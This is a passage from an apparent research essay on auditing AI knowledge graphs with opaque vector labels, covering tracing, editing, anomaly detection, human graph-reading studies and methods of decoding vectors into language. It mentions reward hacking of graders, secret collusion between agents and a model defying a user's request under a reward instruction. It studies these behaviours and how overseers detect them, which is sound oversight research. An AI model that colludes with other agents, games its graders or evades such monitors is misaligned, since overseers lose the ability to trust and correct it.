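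None of these rules detects a false belief. Kolluri and colleagues state that information-flow control can't guarantee safety against the model's hallucinations or misunderstandings. If the medical system misreads a trusted report and stores the opposite of the drug's reported effect, the mistaken claim may still have a trusted tag, and every policy will then allow it through.

### Deleting a node

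A trace shows what a recommendation could depend on. To find out what it does depend on, an investigator can delete a node, run the system again and compare the results. If deleting node C changes the advice, the system was probably using C, whatever C means. This also directly tests whether the system uses the graph at all. The investigator only has to understand the output, which in a medical system is advice in words.

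A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose either of two claims would be enough to justify the drug. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Deleting both would reveal the mistake, but a graph with 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to test.

A change in the answer can also be misleading. The system may never have run with a gap in that part of the graph, and the gap itself may make it behave oddly. Deleting other nodes with a similar number of connections would provide a comparison. Investigators should also repeat each test, since many AI systems give different answers to the same question. If the system recommends the drug in 16 of 20 runs before the deletion and 12 of 20 after it, chance could easily explain the difference.

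### Withdrawing a discredited source

Suppose investigators learn that trial T was fraudulent and want to withdraw everything that depends on it. A program that only followed arrows forwards from T would reach the claim, the drug and blood pressure, so it would delete the system's concept of blood pressure and leave the recommendation in place. As with tracing, the program has to take account of what each arrow means. It should go forwards from T to the claim T reports, then backwards to the recommendation that relies on that claim.

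The program also needs a rule for claims with several sources. If two independent trials each show that the drug works, the program should keep the claim when one trial is removed. If the claim comes from comparing the results of two trials, the program should withdraw it when either is removed. The arrows can look identical in the two cases, so a program that can't distinguish them will withdraw either too many claims or too few.

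Merging makes withdrawal harder. Suppose a fraudulent trial contributes to ten merged bundles, each of which contributes to ten more, and each of those to another ten. It has then affected 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 bundles, most of which may contain mainly sound information. Engineers could delete them all or rebuild them without the trial. Rebuilding requires the original sources and a record of how the system merged them, but it still doesn't require translating the labels.

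Neither method covers what a neural network has already stored in its parameters. After a withdrawal, investigators would have to ask the system about the drug again to see whether it still gave the old advice.

### Editing a claim

Drexler expects people to be able to correct a store in roughly the way they edit a set of statements, if it represents entities, concepts and rules separately, in a form people can interpret. If many agents share the store, one correction could reach all of them without retraining. By contrast, he says in *LLMs and Beyond* that there is no tractable way to correct the knowledge in conventional language models.

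Separate representations are enough for deletion. An editor who is told which sentence is wrong can cross it out without knowing the language, but can't write the correct one. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct C rather than delete it would need a vector that means "lowers".

They might get one by changing part of the existing label, as McCoy and colleagues did when they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. But those researchers edited a temporary representation of a simple sentence and knew each word's role, so their success doesn't show how well edits would work in a permanent store with millions of linked claims.

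The engineer could instead write the correction in English and let the system turn it into a vector, but if the system misread the original report, it may misread the correction too. Asking the system questions about the drug would catch some mistakes, although an inverted reading can still produce correct answers.

Even a correct replacement can have side effects:

- The old label may have held a second claim, such as "causes fainting". Replacing the whole label would correct the effect on blood pressure and silently remove the warning.
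- Other nodes may contain conclusions that the system drew from the old claim. They will stay wrong unless somebody withdraws or recalculates them.
- The corrected claim may come up in similarity searches for different questions from the original.

An editor working in English also faces the second problem, since correcting one page of an encyclopedia doesn't correct the others. But that editor can search for the drug's name and read the other pages that mention it. The first problem is much worse with opaque labels, because the editor can't list what has been lost. Deletion is easy without a translation, but it carries the same risk.

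### Comparing two versions

Software engineers often review a change by comparing the new version of a file with the old one. A hospital could do the same with its graph, using a program that lists every added, removed or reconnected node and every label whose numbers have changed. If reviewers approved last month's version, they can concentrate on the differences. This requires a saved copy of the old version and node identifiers that stay the same between versions.

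The comparison works best when the numbers keep their meaning. Retraining may change every number in the store without changing what any label represents. In the simplest case, it rotates the whole space of vectors by a matrix *Q*. All the labels then look different, but

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb)=a\cdot b$$

so the angles between them are the same as before. Reviewers should therefore compare the arrangement of the labels instead of the labels themselves. If C has moved relative to its neighbours, something about it has probably changed.

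Readers can learn little about how much a change matters from how far the label has moved. Suppose a label is the sum of ten vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, one for each thing it represents. Replacing any one of them with an unrelated vector of the same length gives a cosine similarity of 9/10 between the old label and the new one, whether the system has corrected the date of a drug trial or reversed the drug's reported effect.

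### Searching for known dangers

If a developer already has examples of harmful content, such as instructions for making a poison, it can have the system encode them and search the store for similar vectors. Because the developer knows what the examples mean, the search works even if every other label is opaque. It can show that a label is close to something dangerous, which most structural checks can't do, and it uses the numbers in the labels, not just the graph's connections.

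Two vectors of 4,096 numbers are unlikely to have a similarity of 0.5 by chance, since that would be more than 30 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

Related but harmless content is a bigger problem. A warning about the poison might share nine of its ten components with the instructions, which would give a similarity of 0.9. Meanwhile, a label that contains one harmful claim and nine unrelated ones would have a similarity to that claim of only

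$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32$$

A search with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the warning and miss the harmful claim. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both, along with much else that partly resembles the example. The search also can't find a kind of harm that nobody has seen before, and developers would have to re-encode their examples after any retraining that changed the vectors.

### Unusual patterns and false alarms

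A program can look for harm without examples by learning which patterns of connection are normal and flagging the exceptions. It might flag a claim that hundreds of recommendations rely on but that appears in no source, or a node that has suddenly gained a thousand connections. The program needs a record of normal activity that is free of the problem. If manufacturers have paid for most of the trials in a store, the program will learn that manufacturer funding is normal.

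The same approach can work on messages between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Rose and others in which detecting secret collusion between AI agents sometimes required combining signals from several of them. For example, three agents might each send an ordinary number of messages, but a graph of all their messages might show that they always contact one another just before a large order. That pattern would be a good reason to investigate, though the agents might be coordinating their orders sensibly.

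False alarms become overwhelming when harm is rare. Suppose a store has 1,000,000 small subgraphs, each about the size of the drug example, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector finds 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 harmful subgraphs and about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{10\times 0.9}{10\times 0.9+999{,}990\times 0.01}\approx\frac{9}{10{,}009}\approx 0.09\%$$

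or about one in 1,100. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless subgraph in 111,000.

If the labels were in words, a reviewer might dismiss most of the false alarms quickly. At ten seconds each, checking all 10,009 alarms would take about 28 hours. If the labels are opaque, the reviewer can't tell from them which of the 10,009 unusual patterns are harmful. Reading the linked source documents would help, but at five minutes per alarm, this would take 834 hours, or about 21 working weeks. It would also miss cases where the document is sound but the system has misread it. A reviewer who had time to check only 100 randomly chosen alarms would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one harmful subgraph.

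Requiring two detectors to agree removes more false alarms when they make different mistakes. If a second detector has the same accuracy as the first and makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm leaves about 8 harmful subgraphs and 100 harmless ones, which is manageable. But two detectors that examine the same connections will probably make many of the same mistakes, since both would flag a new field of medicine as unusual. If the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 remain. A check based on different evidence, such as whether deleting the subgraph changes any advice, would probably share fewer of the first detector's mistakes, although plenty of harmless knowledge changes advice too.

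The same detector is much more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose doctors notice a bad recommendation, and a trace leads to 50 subgraphs, one of which caused the error. The detector has a 90% chance of flagging that one, and it raises a false alarm about once in every two investigations.

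## How well people read graphs

After a bad recommendation, a program can narrow the search to 50 small subgraphs, but a person still has to look at them. Drexler's argument requires that people can follow the connections in graphs of the size being used. Nearly anyone can follow a graph with six nodes and six arrows. If the 50 subgraphs were each that size and shared no nodes, a single drawing of them all would have 300 nodes, and experiments suggest that people have trouble following the connections in much smaller graphs than that.

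### Where people lose the path

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, showed network drawings to 22 people with a background in computer science. The 42 drawings had between 25 and 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. In each drawing, participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it. They didn't need to know what any node stood for, so the experiment tested only their ability to read structure.

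| Edges per node | Size from which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

In the densest drawings with 75 or more nodes, people answered correctly about one time in six. Random guessing would have done as well, because the right answer was always a number from one to six.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues also recorded brain activity and pupil size. Both mostly rose as the task got harder, then fell on the hardest drawings, probably because people had stopped trying. The fall occurred even among people who gave a definite answer instead of "unsure". This is worrying for oversight, because a hospital would receive an answer whether or not the overseer had stopped trying.

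By these figures, most people could probably find a path in the earlier example of 50 nodes and 80 edges, which has 1.6 edges per node. The bundle built through three rounds of merging is a harder case because its history has about 1,100 nodes, over six times as many as the largest drawing in the experiment. But if no bundle is used twice, that history is a tree with about one edge per node. It has only one path between any two nodes and can be drawn without crossing lines, so people might find it easier to read than a smaller graph with many crossing lines.

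The total number of edges and the number of nodes in the drawing each accounted on its own for about 70% of the variation in difficulty, while the length and straightness of the path were poor predictors. Software that hides everything unrelated to the recommendation would therefore help an overseer.

The thresholds would probably be higher with such software. Participants weren't allowed to explore with the mouse, and the drawings used one type of generated graph and one layout method. There is little other evidence about size. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of 152 experiments on network drawings, found that researchers rarely test the limits directly and tend to pick sizes they assume people can handle. Yoghourdjian and colleagues add that the few studies with hundreds or thousands of nodes let people filter or summarise the graph, so participants saw only a small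 part of it at once.

A graph can also be shown as a table with a row and a column for each node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected. Earlier research found such tables easier to use than drawings for many tasks on dense graphs, but not for following paths, which someone tracing a recommendation has to do.

### Looking for mistakes in a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to oversight. They asked 125 undergraduates to check ten worked solutions each to school maths problems. The solutions were four to seven steps long. Students decided whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if it wasn't.

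One group read plain chain-of-thought text, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. The other groups used interactive versions of the same reasoning, shown as highlighted text, pseudo-code, or a graph. In the graph, nodes showed the quantities in the problem and edges showed the operations connecting them.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
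|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph group was 12.1 percentage points more accurate at judging solutions than the plain-text group (*p* = 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the graph wasn't significantly better than the other two interactive formats, and no two formats differed significantly in how long people took.

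It is hard to attribute the graph's advantage over plain text to its connections, because all three interactive formats also had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the question beside the solution, while the plain text had none of these. The graph may add something beyond these features, but the experiment was too small to show that its five-point lead over interactive text wasn't due to chance.

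The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who answered "incorrect" every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than the average of every group. Identifying the faulty step is a better measure because it is much harder to guess, and students who used the graph scored 19 points higher on it than those who used plain text. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the results provide little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for incorrect ones.

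Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, identifying the step and time. Three different measures would almost never give identical results, so at least some of these values are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between pairs of formats do differ between measures, but the overall tests need rechecking.

Even at face value, the results depend on readable labels. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet. If a solution converted 60 inches to 6 feet, a student could spot the mistake by reading the node for that step, but with opaque labels the faulty graph would look the same as the correct one.

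Most of the nine types of planted error, such as a wrong sum, a wrong operation, a miscount or a wrong unit, can leave every connection in the graph in place. But a missing step might leave a gap, and an invented number might appear as a node with nothing leading to it.

### Longer chains of reasoning

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for examining reasoning that is longer than in school maths problems, with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. It splits the text into sentences, uses a language model to work out which sentences rely on which, and draws these dependencies. Automated checks look for factual and logical errors. ReasonDiag marks suspected errors in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

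One test user, a maths student, was examining a calculation with 97 steps. She selected the final answer and followed the red lines back to an early step. The step was to borrow one from the thousands, but the model had never reduced the thousands digit. The graph led her to the right step, and she recognised the error by reading the step's text.

The other user was checking an answer about baseball statistics. He noticed that a section of the graph with many connections had no link to the final answer. When he read that section, he found that the model had collected facts about one player and then dropped him without making the necessary comparison. An overseer could also notice the missing link if the labels were opaque, but might not be able to tell whether the model had forgotten the player or properly rejected him.

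The sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for help with locating errors. The ratings reflect their opinions rather than the number of errors they found, and nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. One participant complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which", much as one would expect from the experiments on shortest paths.

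Users also have to read the steps marked in red carefully, because the automated checks often flag correct steps. When Chen and colleagues tested the checks on 13 chains of reasoning, the checks caught about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the flagged steps were wrong.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) let people edit the graph as well as read it. Users could flag a step, delete it along with everything that followed from it, or add their own step for the language model to continue from. On a set of school maths problems, the final answers were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought text. On planning tasks, the gap was 24 percentage points.

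The Vis-CoT result doesn't show that graphs help people find errors. Vis-CoT users could write the correct step themselves, while users in the text group could only accept a solution or ask for a new one, so some of the improvement probably came from people solving the problem. The study had only 24 participants, split between the groups, and Pather and colleagues report no significance tests.

There may not have been much of a graph to read, either. For an ordinary chain of reasoning, Vis-CoT draws an edge from each step to the next,

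$$E=\{(v_1,v_2),(v_2,v_3),\dots,(v_{n-1},v_n)\}$$

which is a straight line. It records the order of the steps, which the text already gives, and not which earlier facts each step uses. In one example, a model was counting the legs on a farm and added two for the farmer. The user deleted that step and the total after it, which left the correct answer of 98. The user needed to know that the step was about the farmer. On a line of nine opaque nodes, nothing would have made the eighth look suspicious.

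Users also trusted the answers much more with Vis-CoT (4.6 out of 5, against 2.8). Higher trust is only good if people trust the right answers, and the trust scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When seeing the workings makes people worse

Showing people how a model works can also make them overlook a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

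The formula for predicting apartment prices added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000, which made the predicted price far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't, even though seeing the formula might have helped them notice the error.

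The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, people made their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse without the message, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown.

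People who saw a formula with two features were better than the other groups at one oversight task, predicting the model's output. But those who saw eight features were worse at it than the other groups, even though all eight numbers were visible and correctly named. Just displaying the numbers in a vector label would be unlikely to help anyone.

These experiments used members of the public, one small model and one kind of decision. A doctor reviewing a drug recommendation might behave differently. Still, the negative effect appeared in three of the four experiments, so it is probably not due to chance.

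Zhou and colleagues' later results seem to show the opposite, but the two groups of participants were looking for different things. The students were checking displayed steps, one of which contained the mistake. The people pricing apartments had a formula that was working as designed but didn't suit this apartment. A better display would help the students but could distract the people pricing apartments.

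An overseer of the medical system would face both kinds of mistake. A readable graph should make it easier to notice that C has the drug's effect backwards. It might also make it harder to notice that the patient has an allergy the graph doesn't mention, because the overseer is concentrating on the arrows. If the labels are opaque, the graph won't help the overseer notice errors in them, but it could still be distracting.

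The experiments suggest two precautions. Doctors could write down their own recommendation before opening the graph, as participants did in the third experiment. However, that experiment also changed which earlier estimate people saw when they made their final one. Software could also warn doctors about unusual cases. The warnings in the fourth experiment were always right because the researchers had created the unusual apartments. A real system would give some false alarms, and people may learn to ignore its warnings.

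### How much the labels contribute

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, are closer to Drexler's proposal because their nodes represent parts of a language model's internal processing rather than sentences it wrote. Each part, called a feature, tends to become active for a particular kind of text. Each edge is an estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another while the model answered a particular prompt.

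The full graph is too large to read, so analysts first use software to remove the nodes with the least influence on the answer. They then work out what each remaining feature represents, mostly by reading text that activates it, and group features with related meanings. Of these steps, only the pruning can be done without labels. If five features respond to mentions of Texas, an analyst can merge them into one node called "Texas". Without labels, a program could group features that have similar connections, but the analyst would still have to find out what the group represents.

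People don't always use labels they can read. Siau, Wand and Benbasat (1997), in *The relative importance of structural constraints and surface semantics in information modeling*, studied how experts interpret diagrams of an organisation's information. The experts relied almost entirely on the diagrams' structural rules and ignored the meaning of the words, even when the structure contradicted the real situation. If specialists in AI oversight do the same, they might miss a reversed claim in a graph even when its labels are clear.

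No experiment seems to have shown people a graph of an AI system's knowledge or reasoning with unreadable labels and counted the mistakes they found. In the closest study, researchers gave 42 students and practitioners six diagrams of business processes and asked yes-or-no questions about their structure and behaviour. Some participants saw diagrams that named each task with descriptive text, such as "check credit limit", while others saw only capital letters. The researchers concluded that such differences in content affected understanding, as did the reader's background and the design of the diagram.

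That experiment shows that researchers can study the effect of labels separately from the effect of structure. But answering questions about a diagram is different from finding a false claim in it, and capital letters are much easier to tell apart and remember than vectors.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the connections and the labels separately, with people assigned at random to one of four conditions:

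| | Readable labels | Opaque labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Connections shown** | A graph in words | The same graph with a meaningless code for each label |
| **Connections hidden** | Ordinary prose with the same facts | A list of the codes |

Nodes with the same label would need to have the same code. Participants should also know what a real overseer would know, such as which node is the recommendation and which are sources. Without that information, the experiment would understate how well people can read opaque graphs.

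The condition with words but no connections is hard to design, because words can state connections. For example, "The manufacturer funded the trial" describes an edge, and removing such sentences would also remove facts. Prose is probably the best choice for this condition, since many overseers would read prose if they had no graph.

Half of the graphs should each contain one planted error, either in the connections or in a label, and the rest should contain none. For example, a recommendation might rest on one trial when the rules require two, or a claim might be that a drug raises blood pressure when, according to the linked report, the drug lowers it. Researchers should report results for the two types of error separately, because a good result on missing sources could otherwise hide a complete failure on reversed claims.

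They should also count false alarms. If *H* is the share of faulty graphs that people flag and *F* is the share of sound graphs that they flag, a simple score is

$$J=H-F$$

Someone who flags every graph gets *H* = 1 and *F* = 1, so *J* = 0. The same strategy would have scored 90% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Someone who flags 70% of the faulty graphs and 20% of the sound ones gets *J* = 0.5.

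Comparing the two opaque conditions would test the weak version of Drexler's argument, that visible connections help people who can't read the labels. Visible connections probably do help with errors in the connections themselves. Comparing the opaque graph with prose would show what a hospital might gain or lose by replacing readable passages with vectors. These gains and losses could well differ between the two types of error.

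The errors in labels also provide a check on the experiment. If the codes are meaningless and the anchors don't give the answer away, people with opaque labels should score about zero on reversed claims, whether or not they can see the connections. A higher score would mean that some other clue was helping them.

The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of errors found, researchers need roughly

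$$n\approx\frac{16\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.1^2}=400$$

judgements of faulty graphs in each condition. If each person checks 20 graphs, ten of them faulty, that is 40 people per condition, or 160 in all. The true number would be higher, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and because testing each type of error separately divides the judgements between them. Finding out whether connections help more when labels are opaque than when they are readable would take about twice as many people again.

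Researchers would also have to choose the size of the graphs. With six nodes, almost everyone could follow the connections, so every condition that shows them might look more helpful than it would be with larger graphs. With 100 nodes and 200 edges, most people would probably fail regardless of the labels. Testing a range of sizes, with and without software to hide irrelevant nodes, would show whether an advantage in small examples holds in graphs large enough to be useful.

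## Methods of turning vector labels into language

Researchers can compare readable graphs with opaque ones by replacing a graph's words with codes. An overseer of a real store would instead need a decoder to turn vectors into words. Several kinds of decoder exist, although most were designed for other vectors, such as those inside language models or those that search engines compare. In practice, they differ mainly in what people need before they can build one.

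| Decoder | What people need to build it | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained with the system | Text for the system to encode and write out again | Labels that stand for sentences |
| Text inverter | Any text, and the encoder that made the vectors | Labels made from one short passage |
| Language model that reads vectors | The model that made the vectors | Labels taken from inside a language model |
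| Dictionary of features | Many vectors, with examples of what produced them | Labels that combine recurring topics |
| Alignment of two vector spaces | Many vectors from each space, but no matched pairs | An unfamiliar system's labels for familiar things |
| Search for equations | The graph, and measurements of what it describes | Labels for quantities |

### Training the decoder with the labels

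Drexler suggests training a system to turn text into a graph and back. The half that turns graphs into text can then be used as a decoder. The training data can be ordinary documents or translations.

SONAR, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot introduced at Meta in 2023, converts single sentences to vectors and back. Its encoder turns a sentence in any of 200 languages into 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into a sentence in any of the same languages. The researchers trained it on translated pairs, with a penalty for distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. A German sentence and its English translation share few words, so their vectors have to represent mainly their meaning.

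Another group at Meta used SONAR in *Large Concept Models* (2024) to build a model that works one sentence at a time. The model takes the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one, which the SONAR decoder turns into text. The group trained versions with 1.6 billion parameters on about 1.3 trillion tokens, and later one with 7 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion. This is close to what Drexler wants, since the input and output are text and the model works on vectors in between, but the vectors form a sequence rather than a graph.

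Predicting the next sentence's vector is harder than encoding an existing sentence, because many sentences could reasonably come next. A model that minimises squared error will predict roughly the average of their vectors. That average may not correspond to any sentence, but the decoder will still turn it into one. The group got better results from diffusion models, which generate a vector for one possibility instead of averaging them all. They also found that small changes to some vectors changed the meaning of the decoded sentence.

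The group kept SONAR fixed while training the new model, so the vectors' meanings couldn't shift away from what the decoder had learned. That would help an overseer, but a fixed space built from sentences limits labels to roughly what a sentence can express, and Drexler uses vectors because they can express more. If engineers let the labels develop freely, they have to keep retraining the decoder, and they have no reference text for concepts that people have never written about.

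### Recovering the original text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether vectors of documents are safer to store in a database than the documents themselves, as companies often assume. Its method, vec2text, starts by guessing the text behind a vector. It then encodes the guess, compares the result with the target vector, and uses the difference to write a better guess. Training examples are easy to produce, because anyone with access to the encoder can feed it text and record the vectors.

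After repeated corrections, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 25 words each). It also recovered full names from vectors of clinical notes. This ability is a privacy risk, but it is useful to an overseer whose labels come from short passages. If C's label is the vector of a sentence from the trial report, vec2text could probably recover the sentence, including whether it contains "raises" or "lowers".

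The original method needs a new inverter for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with a guided search for text whose vector is close to the target. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) instead aligns the unknown vectors with a familiar space, using texts whose vectors are known in both. A single text allowed partial reconstruction, and results stopped improving at about 1,000 texts. A store with links to its source documents could easily supply that many.

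An inverter is much less useful for a label that did not come from a text. For example, the bundle built through three rounds of merging combines about 1,000 original bundles. The search would return the passage with the nearest vector, which might resemble one of the originals or none of them. The overseer can at least treat the remaining distance between the passage's vector and the label as a warning.

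### Asking a language model about a vector

Language models can describe some of their own internal vectors. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) requires no training. A researcher gives a model a prompt with a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's internal vector with the one to be described, and lets the model continue the text. Pan et al. (2024) trained a model for the task, which they called LatentQA. They took vectors from conversations in which hidden instructions told the assistant how to behave, for instance like a pirate, and trained the model to answer questions about that behaviour from the vectors alone.

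Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. Besides Pan's questions, they used yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the vectors. To insert a vector *v* at a placeholder whose own vector is *h*, they rescale it to the same length and add it:

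$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors of very different sizes. Training also takes little compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took ten hours on one high-end chip.

One test of the oracles used models trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. Another test used models trained on facts about 100 invented people and then shown only a person's name. The name doesn't reveal facts such as a favourite food, so recovering the input text isn't enough to answer the questions. Oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

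The second test resembles a question about a node in a graph. An overseer who asks about drug D wants to know what the system has stored about it, and these scores suggest that an oracle would usually fail to answer. However, the vectors may not have contained the facts. The models that had learned these facts answered over 80% of open questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

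An oracle suits an overseer who already knows what to ask. The question can also bias the oracle's answer. For example, "Does D lower blood pressure?" suggests a plausible answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that simple rewording changed its own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

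Their alternative needs neither questions nor known answers. They train two language models together. The verbaliser turns a vector *h* into a written description *z*, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector and *h̄* is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

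This measure doesn't reward readable English, and in some early runs the score rose while the text was garbled. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text behind each vector. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions read like notes on what the model is thinking about, but they include many false details. The unexplained variance could also matter a great deal to an overseer, because the difference between "raises" and "lowers" might account for very little of the variance.

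The reconstructor turns English into vectors, so it might also supply the vector an engineer needs to correct C. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, rebuilt vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's internal state. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked about half the time. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones, because its instructions included a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. This edit is close to reversing the effect of a drug, but it applied to one response rather than a permanent store.

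The same approach can describe how a vector has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to differences between the secret-word models and the original models, and recovers the secret word for most of them. It also finds that an autoencoder usually still works after its model has been lightly retrained, even if the autoencoder itself hasn't been. A hospital comparing two versions of its graph could use such a tool to describe how its labels changed, if retraining hadn't rotated the whole vector space.

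### Which representations can be put into words

A decoder may also fail because the content is hard to put into words. Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They compare language models with a theory of human consciousness in which a small set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is not.

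A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens averages a representation's effect on a model's later output over many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The researchers who use the lens argue that these concepts form a privileged set and that most of the model's processing happens outside it.

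If labels in a QNR store divide in the same way, some would correspond to words the system is ready to use, and others would affect its behaviour without corresponding to such words. The lens suits the first kind. An overseer could check whether C makes the system more likely to write "lowers" or "raises" across many prompts.

But a separate decoder can sometimes describe what the model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, phrasing the request in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model did better from descriptions of its own internal vectors than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader could often do without the vectors. But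 an overseer of an opaque store may have no text to read.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a vector into parts before anyone tries to name them. It learns a long list of directions *dᵢ*, called features, and rebuilds each vector *x* from a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant vector and each *fᵢ* is the strength of a feature, which is usually zero. Training needs only a large collection of vectors. People or language models then name each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew.

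The method also works on vectors that stand for whole documents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) applied it to vectors of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. A document vector is closer to a QNR label than a language model's passing internal state is, and the study shows how a dictionary might help with a label that holds several claims. It might list C's features as "blood pressure", "lowers" and "fainting". But the list wouldn't show whether the drug lowers blood pressure and causes fainting or lowers the risk of fainting, because it has no syntax.

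Naming the features is the weak point, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). It takes the longest, and a name that predicts well when a feature is active in one set of texts may fail in another. In an opaque store, people might also have no texts to examine. They could use the source documents behind the labels that use a feature, which is another reason to keep the links between labels and their sources.

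A dictionary is also limited to the concepts it learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the root cause of odd behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Marks and colleagues had earlier trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Sparse features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but no feature represented the idea that connected them, and access to the features didn't reliably improve the agents' success. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes identified the cause even without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both tools on general text that never mentioned the flaws, but the autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation.

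### Working out meaning from use

People can also learn what a vector means by watching what a system does with it. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) tried this on a game with up to 20 coloured shapes. A speaker sees which shapes are targets and sends a message, and a listener who sees only the shapes has to pick out the targets. Andreas and Klein trained a neural network to play both roles without any examples of human language, using messages of 64 numbers. They also had phrases that people had written for the same game, such as "all the green objects that are not a triangle".

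One study translated a network's messages by keeping each message's numbers fixed and giving the listener other sets of shapes. If the listener always picked the shapes that a human phrase described, the message and the phrase had the same meaning in the game. The network's messages agreed with the most common human description on 92% of individual shapes. In 35% of cases, they agreed on every shape in every set tested.

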